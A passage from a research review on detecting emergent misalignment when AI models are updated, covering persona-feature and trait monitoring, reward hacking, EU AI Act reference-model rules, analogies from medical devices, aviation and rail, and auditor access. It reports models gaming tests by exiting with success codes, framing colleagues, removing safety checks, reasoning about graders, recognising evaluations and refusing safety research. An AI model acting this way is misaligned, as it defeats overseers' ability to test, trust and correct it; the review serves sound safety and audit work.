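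The toxic persona feature would have missed a different fault. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers barely activated this feature, but the model gave some misaligned answers within five to ten training steps, many of them close to gibberish. Wang and colleagues think this is probably not the same phenomenon as emergent misalignment. When they excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

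Even within emergent misalignment, one feature does not capture all the changes. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from behaviour, treating emergent misalignment as a pattern of changes in separate behaviours rather than a single rate. Deception rose especially consistently. The behaviour was judged by language models, which can misread intent and miss subtle cases.

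### Whether the feature rises before the behaviour

The best evidence that a model's internals can give early warning of misalignment comes from training on mixtures of good and bad data. Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad ones. At 5% bad examples, the toxic persona was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. If the coding assistant's update contained 300 insecure answers among 6,000, comparing the toxic persona's activity before and after the update could detect a problem that the 44 prompts would miss.

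A more specific behavioural test might also have raised an alarm. As the share of insecure code increased, the score on a test for vulnerabilities in the model's own code rose above its normal level before the scores on tests of broader misbehaviour did. Each mixture also produced a separate model, so the results do not show whether the feature rises first during a single training run.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested the timing directly. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they found a direction in the original model by contrasting prompts that embody the trait with prompts that contradict it. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. A predictor trained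 on earlier fine-tunes estimated the misalignment rate from these seven measurements. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned.

The test of the monitor covered 468 checkpoints of four small open models and used three datasets that the predictor had not seen. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The table compares the monitor with others that used different information.

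| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an evil persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The poor result for sparse autoencoder features does not contradict OpenAI's result, because Nghiem and colleagues fed the changes in the features into a predictor, whereas OpenAI's researchers used steering to find the few features that mattered.

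Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its first alarm before the misalignment rate crossed the 6% limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four, so it gave little advance warning. However, a release check only needs to detect a fault that is already present. The monitor did this with prompts that do not mention the traits and without anyone having to read the model's answers, which is an advantage over OpenAI's procedure.

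The monitor still needed labelled examples of misalignment to train its predictor. When the researchers withheld most of the clearly misaligned examples, the predictor missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints. It missed all of them on a larger Qwen model that it had not been trained on, and 16.4% after the researchers retrained it on data from that model. The original predictor was trained on fine-tunes that adjust a small add-on to the weights, and it missed about 22% when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead.

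Harmless training also changed the models a lot. The researchers fine-tuned some copies on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. The safe training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. The monitor could still tell most of the safe and dangerous models apart because the seven numbers formed different patterns, but a limit on the total change would have produced many false alarms or misses.

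The detection method failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibrating the method did not restore reliable results. This is a measurable case of the faulty reference problem. OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without safety training was one such model, scoring 7% for misalignment before any fine-tuning. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked about everyday problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data could triple the misalignment, but mostly in areas where it already misbehaved.

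Other measurements during training have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models at intervals during a 40-step fine-tune on insecure code and found that, on average, they had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore stop early and use a checkpoint that still behaves well, without examining the model's internals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that signals in the weight updates and gradients were inconsistent and did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Those signals are not features, so the result is not evidence against monitoring the toxic persona feature, but it is evidence that some internal measurements are unreliable.

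Some internal changes recur across fine-tunes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by their connection with misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tune it examined. Reviewers could check those locations first in a later update, but this would help only with faults that resemble the known one.

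### Separating bad advice from its subject

Training a model on medical advice makes features for medicine more active whether the advice is good or bad. These changes can fill the top of a ranking and hide the harmful ones. To address this, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on sound advice and the other on harmful advice in the same field. They then subtracted each feature's average activity in the sound version from its activity in the harmful one.

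Suppose that training a model on harmful medical advice raises a feature for drug names by 0.50 and a feature for manipulation by 0.20, while training it on sound advice raises them by 0.48 and 0.01. The drug feature differs most between the model trained on harmful advice and the original, but the manipulation feature differs most between the two trained models, by 0.19 compared with 0.02 for the drug feature.

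The researchers did this for medical, legal and security advice in four open models with between 7 and 27 billion weights. After training on harmful advice, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on sound advice. In each field, the researchers selected the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these still had nothing to do with alignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation, so removing the effect of the subject had not removed all the irrelevant changes.

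They therefore read the descriptions and selected about 30 features per model by hand, prioritizing jailbreaks, harmful content, deception, mockery and refusal. Of the 126 selected features, 25 (about 20%) caused misalignment when amplified. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. A feature's rank did not predict the strength of its effect.

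To check the selection, the researchers also steered 50 random features per model from the same top-200 lists. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, so reading the descriptions had helped. But the researchers knew from earlier work which subjects to look for, and they acknowledge that they may have missed features whose descriptions don't sound related to misalignment. Reviewers looking for an unknown fault would have less to guide their choice of features.

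Some of the largest falls were in features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. In the Qwen model trained on harmful medical advice, amplifying one of these features, which promotes warnings about safety and consent, reduced misaligned answers from 20.7% to 2.5%. A release check limited to rises would have missed this feature.

The method is hard to apply to an ordinary update because it needs correct data on the same subject as the suspect data. A developer that knew which answers were bad would remove them. Without knowing this, it could have people check a sample of the data, train a second copy of the model on that sample, and compare the two copies. Features related to the subject would largely cancel out, and the remaining differences might point to a fault in the unchecked data. None of these studies tried this, and it would fail if the checkers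 missed the errors in the sample.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for where the features that caused misalignment came from. They searched a million web documents, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, and found that the features were most active on stories about villains, domination and harmful acts, and on mocking or cynical prose. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from them made up to 10.4% of a model's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for the same model when the source texts were random. One interpretation the researchers offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model learned in pretraining to its role as an assistant. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the toxic persona was there from the start, though this method cannot detect new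 features either.

### Misalignment that starts with reward hacking

Few developers would train a product on thousands of deliberately harmful answers. Reward hacking during reinforcement learning is a more plausible way for emergent misalignment to arise by accident. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

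In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 post from UK AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open models. They trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems whose tests could be cheated in three ways, one of which was to exit with a success code before the tests ran. In some runs they described the tricks in the prompt but told the model not to use them, and in others they first trained the model on invented documents about the tricks.

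The models often learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. The worst results came mainly from a test in which the model could frame a colleague. One seven-billion-parameter model framed the colleague 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions drawn from Betley and colleagues' work. A release check that compared activations only on such questions might have missed the situations where the model behaved worst.

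The post reports the models' behaviour and written reasoning but no comparison of their internals, so it leaves open whether a comparison would have caught the problem. Golechha and colleagues have published some of their checkpoints, so others could find out. A good test would be to give reviewers versions of a model from before and after it learned to cheat, without telling them which tests it fails.

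In a small experiment of this kind in OpenAI's study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. They also examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning. Both models scored 0% on the 44 prompts. But in other tests, both were more likely than honest counterparts to claim answers they could not have found without tools, and to remove safety checks that blocked a goal.

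The toxic persona was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart, though less than in models trained on bad advice. Comparing the models' internals therefore revealed a difference that did not appear in the main behavioural test. Using prompts from the tests that the cheating model did badly on, the researchers also found a feature for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Amplifying either feature increased the bad behaviour in all three additional tests. The researchers report these comparisons only for GPT-4o, which learned from written examples, and not for the o3-mini model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

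Reinforcement learning may also change a model in ways that have little to do with an evil character. OpenAI found that as capabilities-focused training went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen, including in alignment tests. Reviewers who monitored only the toxic persona could easily approve a model that had learned to think more about its graders.

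## What medicine, aviation, rail and AI law accept for modified products

Regulators in several industries let a manufacturer win approval for a modified product partly by showing that it resembles one they already accept. AI law now has a similar rule, which concerns what models can do and how developers built them but does not require comparing their internals.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

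The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious, large-scale harm. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

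Before a company that follows the code puts a model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The company can skip some of this work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It has to show this separately for each risk, so it might be able to skip work on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

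A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. A company's own models meet this condition automatically.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

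OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already on the market when the code appeared, so they meet its date condition without a full assessment. Only reasonable doubts about their risks could exclude them.

For the new model to qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference, though the company may disregard small gains that do not materially add to the risk. The company must also know of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect "to result in a material increase in the systemic risk". It must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

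| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Required, unless the company cannot find qualified evaluators | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
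| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |

The company still has to send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the criteria.

The rule suits smaller models that a company releases alongside a larger one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains models like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can use the rule for Sonnet.

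A more capable successor will often fail to qualify. The hypothetical coding assistant, for example, would probably score higher than its predecessor on tests of hacking skill. The limit on scores therefore addresses the worry that people trusted the old model only because it was too weak to do harm. If SecureBio's test of creative biology counted as a relevant benchmark, Anthropic could not have used Opus 4.1 as the reference for Opus 4.5 without arguing that the newer model's slightly higher score did not matter.

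A weakness of the condition about known differences is that a developer has more to explain to the AI Office if it compares the internals of its two models and finds several unexplained features than if it never looks. The required safety margin should make up for this, but the code sets no figure for the margin.

The code appears to prevent long chains of approvals. A model released after July 2025 can become a reference only by completing the full assessment, and a model that relied on comparison with a reference has skipped parts of it. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment that the newer model skipped. This provision does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. At the pace of releases in 2026, the developer may replace that model before the six months end.

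### When a modified model counts as a new one

Under the AI Act, whether a modified model counts as new depends largely on who modified it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same company does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. Months of reinforcement learning by that company therefore do not create a new model in law, however much they change its behaviour. Under an earlier draft, a company would have created a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original training compute to change its own model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

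The final guidelines apply the one-third limit only when another company modifies the model. Above the limit, that company takes on a provider's duties, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* it has to document only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It planned to begin imposing fines in August 2026.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a modification does. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. For a model with 100 billion weights, one pass through 6,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the limit for modifying models with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ operations, more than a million times as much.

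The code of practice sets a different test for the original developer, which has to update its report if a change in the model's abilities, tendencies or use materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, such as further post-training, the developer has to finish a new full assessment before releasing the update. This is a better trigger than compute, but it works only if the developer notices the effect. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an improvement, so it would have had no reason to begin a full assessment, even if sycophancy counted as a systemic risk.

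### Medical devices and the chain of predecessors

In the United States, manufacturers bring many medical devices to market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most applications include no clinical trial.

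In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective, because it mainly establishes similarity to a predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market because it resembled an earlier device, and the chain can run back to products sold before the 1976 law that created the system, many of which never went through a safety review. The EU code makes a similar exception for models on the market before July 2025.

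The ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and socket, is a well-documented failure of this system. Its metal parts could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Its maker, DePuy, obtained clearance without a clinical trial. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades.

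DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. British registry data indicated that 12% to 13% needed replacing within five years, which would be about 11,000 to 12,000 of the hips implanted worldwide. British guidance at the time expected no more than 10% of good artificial hips to need replacing within ten years. The chain of comparisons had allowed drift to accumulate, which can also happen across a series of AI models.

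A manufacturer cannot cite a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market, but it may cite one that its maker withdrew voluntarily. The EU code is stricter because it disqualifies a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A manufacturer that changes its own cleared device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is awkward for machine-learning software, which the manufacturer may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned modifications, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make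 those changes without a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that finds nodules on lung scans. Its plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before.

When another device relies on the software as a predicate, US law also requires its manufacturer to use the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. This prevents comparisons with a later version that might have been retrained several times since the FDA's review.

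The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Providers need no new assessment for changes they determined in advance and documented in the original assessment. Such plans work best for a product with one job and an agreed measure of success. The developer of the coding assistant could plan its routine updates and limit how often the updated assistant may delete files without permission, but it could not list everything that retraining a general-purpose model might change.

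### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design. A manufacturer that changes the design can apply to amend the existing certificate. In the US, the Changed Product Rule then determines which safety regulations apply. The changed parts, and any parts the change affects, normally have to meet the latest regulations. The manufacturer may use older ones if the change is not significant, or if meeting the latest ones would add little to safety or be impractical. Parts the change does not affect need no new assessment.

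Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, which had new engines and a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). By moving part of the tail, MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later asked an international panel to review the certification. The panel's findings, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), and press accounts of them show how the process went:

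1. In June 2012, Boeing applied for approval of the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.
2. The applicable regulations became a mixture. Some dated from 1967, some from the years since, and some were newer than Boeing's application.
3. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It then modified the software to counter a tendency for the nose to rise at low speed, and a relatively benign function became a much more aggressive one.
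4. Boeing employees carried out some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), Boeing did not adequately brief regulators about the system. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that it found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees involved.
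5. Nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
6. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. Nine days later, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond if the tail kept moving by itself. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA's review (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its ability to reset and move the tail repeatedly as the second.

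The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked for individual changes. But the rule did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond. A faulty sensor could trigger MCAS and several alarms at once, but certification relied on old assumptions about how quickly pilots recognise a problem and react. Panel members recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the latest safety regulations.

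MCAS was dangerous because of how it combined with an existing sensor and existing assumptions about pilots, so a review of only an AI model's new features could miss similar dangers.

### Reference systems on the railways

The EU's railway rules are the most explicit about using a reference. When a company makes a significant change to a railway, it identifies the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do this by following a code of practice, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Code of practice* defines as written rules that control specific hazards when applied correctly. It can also compare the new system with a reference system, or estimate the risk directly, as companies often do for complex or innovative changes. An independent body then assesses the work.

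*Use of reference system*, a set of notes on the method, lists the requirements for a reference system. It must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval in the country where the company wants to introduce the new system. Its functions, connections with other systems and operating conditions must be similar to those of the new system. The new system must also adopt the reference's safety measures.

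Suppose a signalling system has worked well for ten years on a commuter line, and a company wants to install it on another line where trains run twice as fast. The old record may still cover a power cut in the control room, but it does not cover hazards that depend on braking distance, so the company has to deal with those in another way.

The requirement to adopt the predecessor's safety measures would be useful for AI too. If the old coding assistant had a good record because a person approved every deletion, that record would be evidence of the new one's safety only if a person still approved every deletion.

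The railway rules also address drift. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must consider recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant. An AI developer following this rule would compare its tenth small update with the model from before the first update, as well as with the ninth.

### Five shared conditions and how neural networks meet them

Despite their differences, the four sets of rules share the same basic conditions.

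| Condition | EU AI code | US medical devices | Airliners | EU railways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with a record | Fully assessed, or on the market before July 2025 | Legally marketed | Already certified | Proven in use and still fit for approval |
| Bounded change | No materially different risk scenario | Same intended use | Existing design largely retained | Similar functions, connections and conditions |
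| Analysis of effects | Known differences that could add risk | Differences in technology | Changed parts and those they affect | Hazards the reference does not cover |
| Repeated tests | Lightweight benchmarks | Performance tests | Tests of the parts affected | Checks on the reference's safety measures |
| Return to full assessment | Model no longer qualifies, or no suitable reference remains | New intended use or new kinds of safety question | Change so extensive that almost everything needs checking | No acceptable reference for a hazard |

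**A reference with a record.** AI models can build up a record quickly because so many people use them, though rare faults may take months to appear. Developers can easily apply the railway test of whether the reference would still qualify for approval, because they can rerun today's tests on the old model. Opus 4.6 sometimes took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's new security exercise, so a regulator would have to reconsider any approval of that model for unsupervised security work.

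An engineer who replaces an aircraft's cabin lights can identify parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts most or all of a network's weights, and the same weights serve many tasks, so no skill or habit is certain to stay the same. Training only a small add-on to the weights does not solve this, since the add-on can influence every answer. Developers can limit the amount of training, as Anthropic did when it exempted small updates from a new audit, but this does not limit how much the model's behavior changes.

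**An analysis of effects** is the condition that neural networks cannot yet meet. Engineers could trace MCAS from the sensor through the flight computer to the tail, and investigators later explained how one wrong reading pushed the nose down. Nobody can yet trace a change in a network's weights to all its effects on behaviour. Researchers have tried comparing the internals of the old and new models, but even for small models this has explained only part of the change in behaviour.

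A partial analysis can still be useful if the developer makes predictions from it. Before running its behavioural tests, the developer of the coding assistant could write down which behaviours it expects to change and by how much. A regulator would have some reason to trust the analysis if the developer had predicted 18 of the 20 largest changes, but if it had predicted only five, the analysis would be a poor basis for claiming that nothing else had changed.

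Repeated tests are easier to run on software than on aircraft, because a developer can run thousands overnight and every copy of the model has the same weights. But a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, detecting laboratory emissions tests and reducing pollution only while they lasted.

The lack of an analysis of effects also makes testing more expensive. Aircraft manufacturers can skip tests of parts that a change does not affect because they know, or think they know, which parts those are. Companies that follow the EU code need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but without an analysis of effects they have little basis for deciding which those are, so the cautious choice is to rerun all the tests after every update.

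In aviation, a change counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. This test suits AI models better than a compute threshold, and Anthropic's pilot report uses its list of 13 claims in a similar way. For the coding assistant, the assumptions might be that a person approves every deletion, that the model cannot write a working exploit, and that people can read its reasoning. If a new version breaks any of them, the developer would have to assess it in full, however similar its internals look. The developer also has to recognise when an assumption no longer holds, which Boeing and the FAA failed to do with their assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

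## What outside auditors need in order to check a comparison

Outside auditors need enough access to repeat an AI company's comparison of two models or run a different one. Without it, they depend on what the company tells them, as the regulators who approved the 737 MAX depended on what Boeing told them about its MCAS flight-control software.

| Access to both models | Comparison it permits | What can still escape |
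|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Comparing answers, with fixed prompts or with agents that write their own | A change that none of the prompts brings out |
| Next-token probabilities | Ranking the tokens whose scores shifted most, or amplifying the shift | The mechanism behind the shift |
| Activations | Crosscoders, averaged activation differences, monitoring of known directions | A change that is inactive on the chosen text |
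| Weights | Subtracting one set of weights from the other, and all the comparisons above | When and why the change arose |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Dating a change and checking for slow drift | The data that caused it |
| Training data | Stage-wise diffing, and searching for hidden triggers or for training prompts that resemble the tests | Data missing from the records |

A developer can also grant only part of a level of access. An interface that returns only the 20 likeliest tokens would hide many of the scores that *Diff Mining* compares. An auditor who can read activations but not alter them could train a crosscoder, but could not steer a feature to check its label. Even for two models as small as Gemma 2 2B, one layer's activations on 100 million tokens fill about 0.9 terabytes at two bytes per number, so an auditor of a large commercial model would probably have to work on the developer's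 computers.

Outsiders have published many comparisons of model internals, but they used open-weight models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, which anyone can download. When outsiders compare commercial models, as Kempf and colleagues did with Gemini, they work from the models' answers alone. The comparisons of internals that accompanied real releases, such as Anthropic's for Sonnet 4.5, came from the developer.

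### The test of an early Claude Opus 4.5

UK AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much an outside team can do with limited access. Anthropic gave the institute an early snapshot of the model, and testing ran for eight days from 13 November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team compared the snapshot with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The team could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models, but not that of GPT-5.

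In each scenario, the model being tested worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its task might be to produce training data that would make another model less inclined to preserve itself, or to choose a monitor for flagging suspicious use. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Sonnet 4.5, the reference model, also played the user and generated the computer's responses.

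A language model then graded the transcripts for sabotage. People read some of the flagged transcripts, and all of those were false alarms. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage. Nobody therefore knows how much sabotage it would have missed.

The researchers had to rebuild some of what Anthropic already had. To make the scenarios resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they intercepted the requests it sends and worked out its tools from those. Their examples of real use were their own staff's sessions, all with Sonnet 4.5. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, but the models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more like tests than real sessions. Records of real safety research at Anthropic might have helped the researchers make those scenarios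 more convincing.

AISI found no sabotage by the snapshot it tested, but Anthropic released a later version to the public. Anthropic ran its own tests on both and reported that the released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot and mentioned being tested somewhat more often. It saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour or in what the model did on its own initiative, so it expected AISI's tests to find no sabotage by the released model either.

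That is an argument from comparison, with the snapshot as the reference, AISI's result as the reason to trust it, and the released model as the candidate. It is a fairly strong example, since the two versions were probably much more alike than two successive products would be, and Anthropic disclosed the differences it had seen. But Anthropic, the company under audit, ran the comparison and judged the result.

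Both reported differences also make it harder to apply AISI's finding to the released model. The snapshot often refused safety research that it considered inappropriate, and a refusal gives little evidence of how honestly it would have done the work. If the released model refused fewer of these tasks, it would do work that AISI had never seen the snapshot do. A model that mentions tests more often may also be recognising more of them. Rerunning a sample of the scenarios on the released model would have addressed both problems.

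Souly and colleagues at AISI made a similar assumption in the other direction. The snapshot was unavailable for one measurement, so they used the released Opus 4.5. They expected the result to hold for the snapshot because the two versions had scored similarly on related measurements.

Anthropic relied on the same reasoning for its trial of instructions for reconstructing a virus. Because such trials take a long time, it ran this one on an earlier snapshot that had no safety training, and used automated tests to conclude that the snapshot was as capable as the released model. The snapshot's result was 1.97, and Anthropic's limit was 2. The released model would have reached that limit with a result about 1.5% higher, and automated tests may not be precise enough to rule out so small a difference.

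Slow tests will often have this problem, because the developer keeps training the model while outsiders examine it. UK AISI worked with pre-release snapshots again in 2026.

### Whether the auditor has the right models

An auditor also needs to know where each model came from and what has happened to it since. The reference the developer supplies should be the model that earned people's trust, and the candidate should be the one users will get. A developer could supply the wrong model by accident, since it may have hundreds of checkpoints with similar names.

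The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. When releasing the first version of the coding assistant, the developer can hash the weights and deposit the result with someone outside the company. If an auditor later computes the same hash from the file the developer supplies, that file is the one the developer hashed at release. The auditor can also hash the candidate and check that the copy on the company's servers matches.

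This works only if the developer deposited the hash at the time. The hash also covers only what is in the file. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's standing instructions, which would have left the hash of the weights unchanged. Developers also often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the rounded copy has a different hash although it behaves almost identically. So the developer would need to deposit a hash of every version it serves, along with the instructions and filters around it.

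An auditor who is not allowed to handle the weights has to watch an employee compute the hash. Some processors can instead sign a statement of what they have loaded, but the auditor then has to trust the processor's maker.

Auditors can also check the deployed model from outside. During the audit, they could record how often the candidate answers "yes" to a set of secret questions, then put the same questions to the public service. Telling a 50% rate from a 55% rate would take about 1,600 answers from each model. The test would miss a backdoor that doesn't affect the answers to the secret questions.

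A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the developer made it, so the developer can also keep a signed training record. Each entry lists the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the resulting checkpoint, and has a digital signature showing who made the entry. If every entry also includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. AISI could have used such a record to find out how much training, and what kind, separated its snapshot from the released Opus 4.5. The record can still be false, because an employee can leave out a batch of training data and sign the entry anyway.

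Old checkpoints are worth keeping because auditors can run new tests on them. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so 50 of them would take up 100 terabytes, which a large company can afford to store. But each extra copy could be stolen, and running an old model may require old software. Before training starts, the developer should commit to a schedule for saving checkpoints, since otherwise it could keep only the ones that look good.

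Researchers have proposed ways to check a training record against the model itself. In proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved checkpoint, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly added harmful data in one. An auditor who repeats ten randomly chosen intervals does 1% of the original computation and has a 1% chance of including that interval. A 95% chance would require repeating 950.

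Processors round numbers slightly differently, so the results never match exactly and the auditor has to allow some tolerance. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to construct a false history that passes. If the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the developer would also need to have saved the model's attempts at the tasks.

A related proposal, proof-of-training-data, relies on models memorising some of what they train on. If a checkpoint predicts the data on the developer's list unusually well, the developer probably used that data. The test is much less useful for finding data that the developer left off the list, which matters because a few thousand examples can be enough to make a model misaligned.

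### The access that auditors had in 2026

METR's access to Anthropic has grown over successive reviews. For its review of the Opus 4 sabotage report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. It assessed the model's similarity to earlier generations from Anthropic's account. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report. Its main disagreement was over how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a misaligned model.

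In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning that the public often does not see, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An auditor with this access to both models can compare their outputs and written reasoning, but not their activations.

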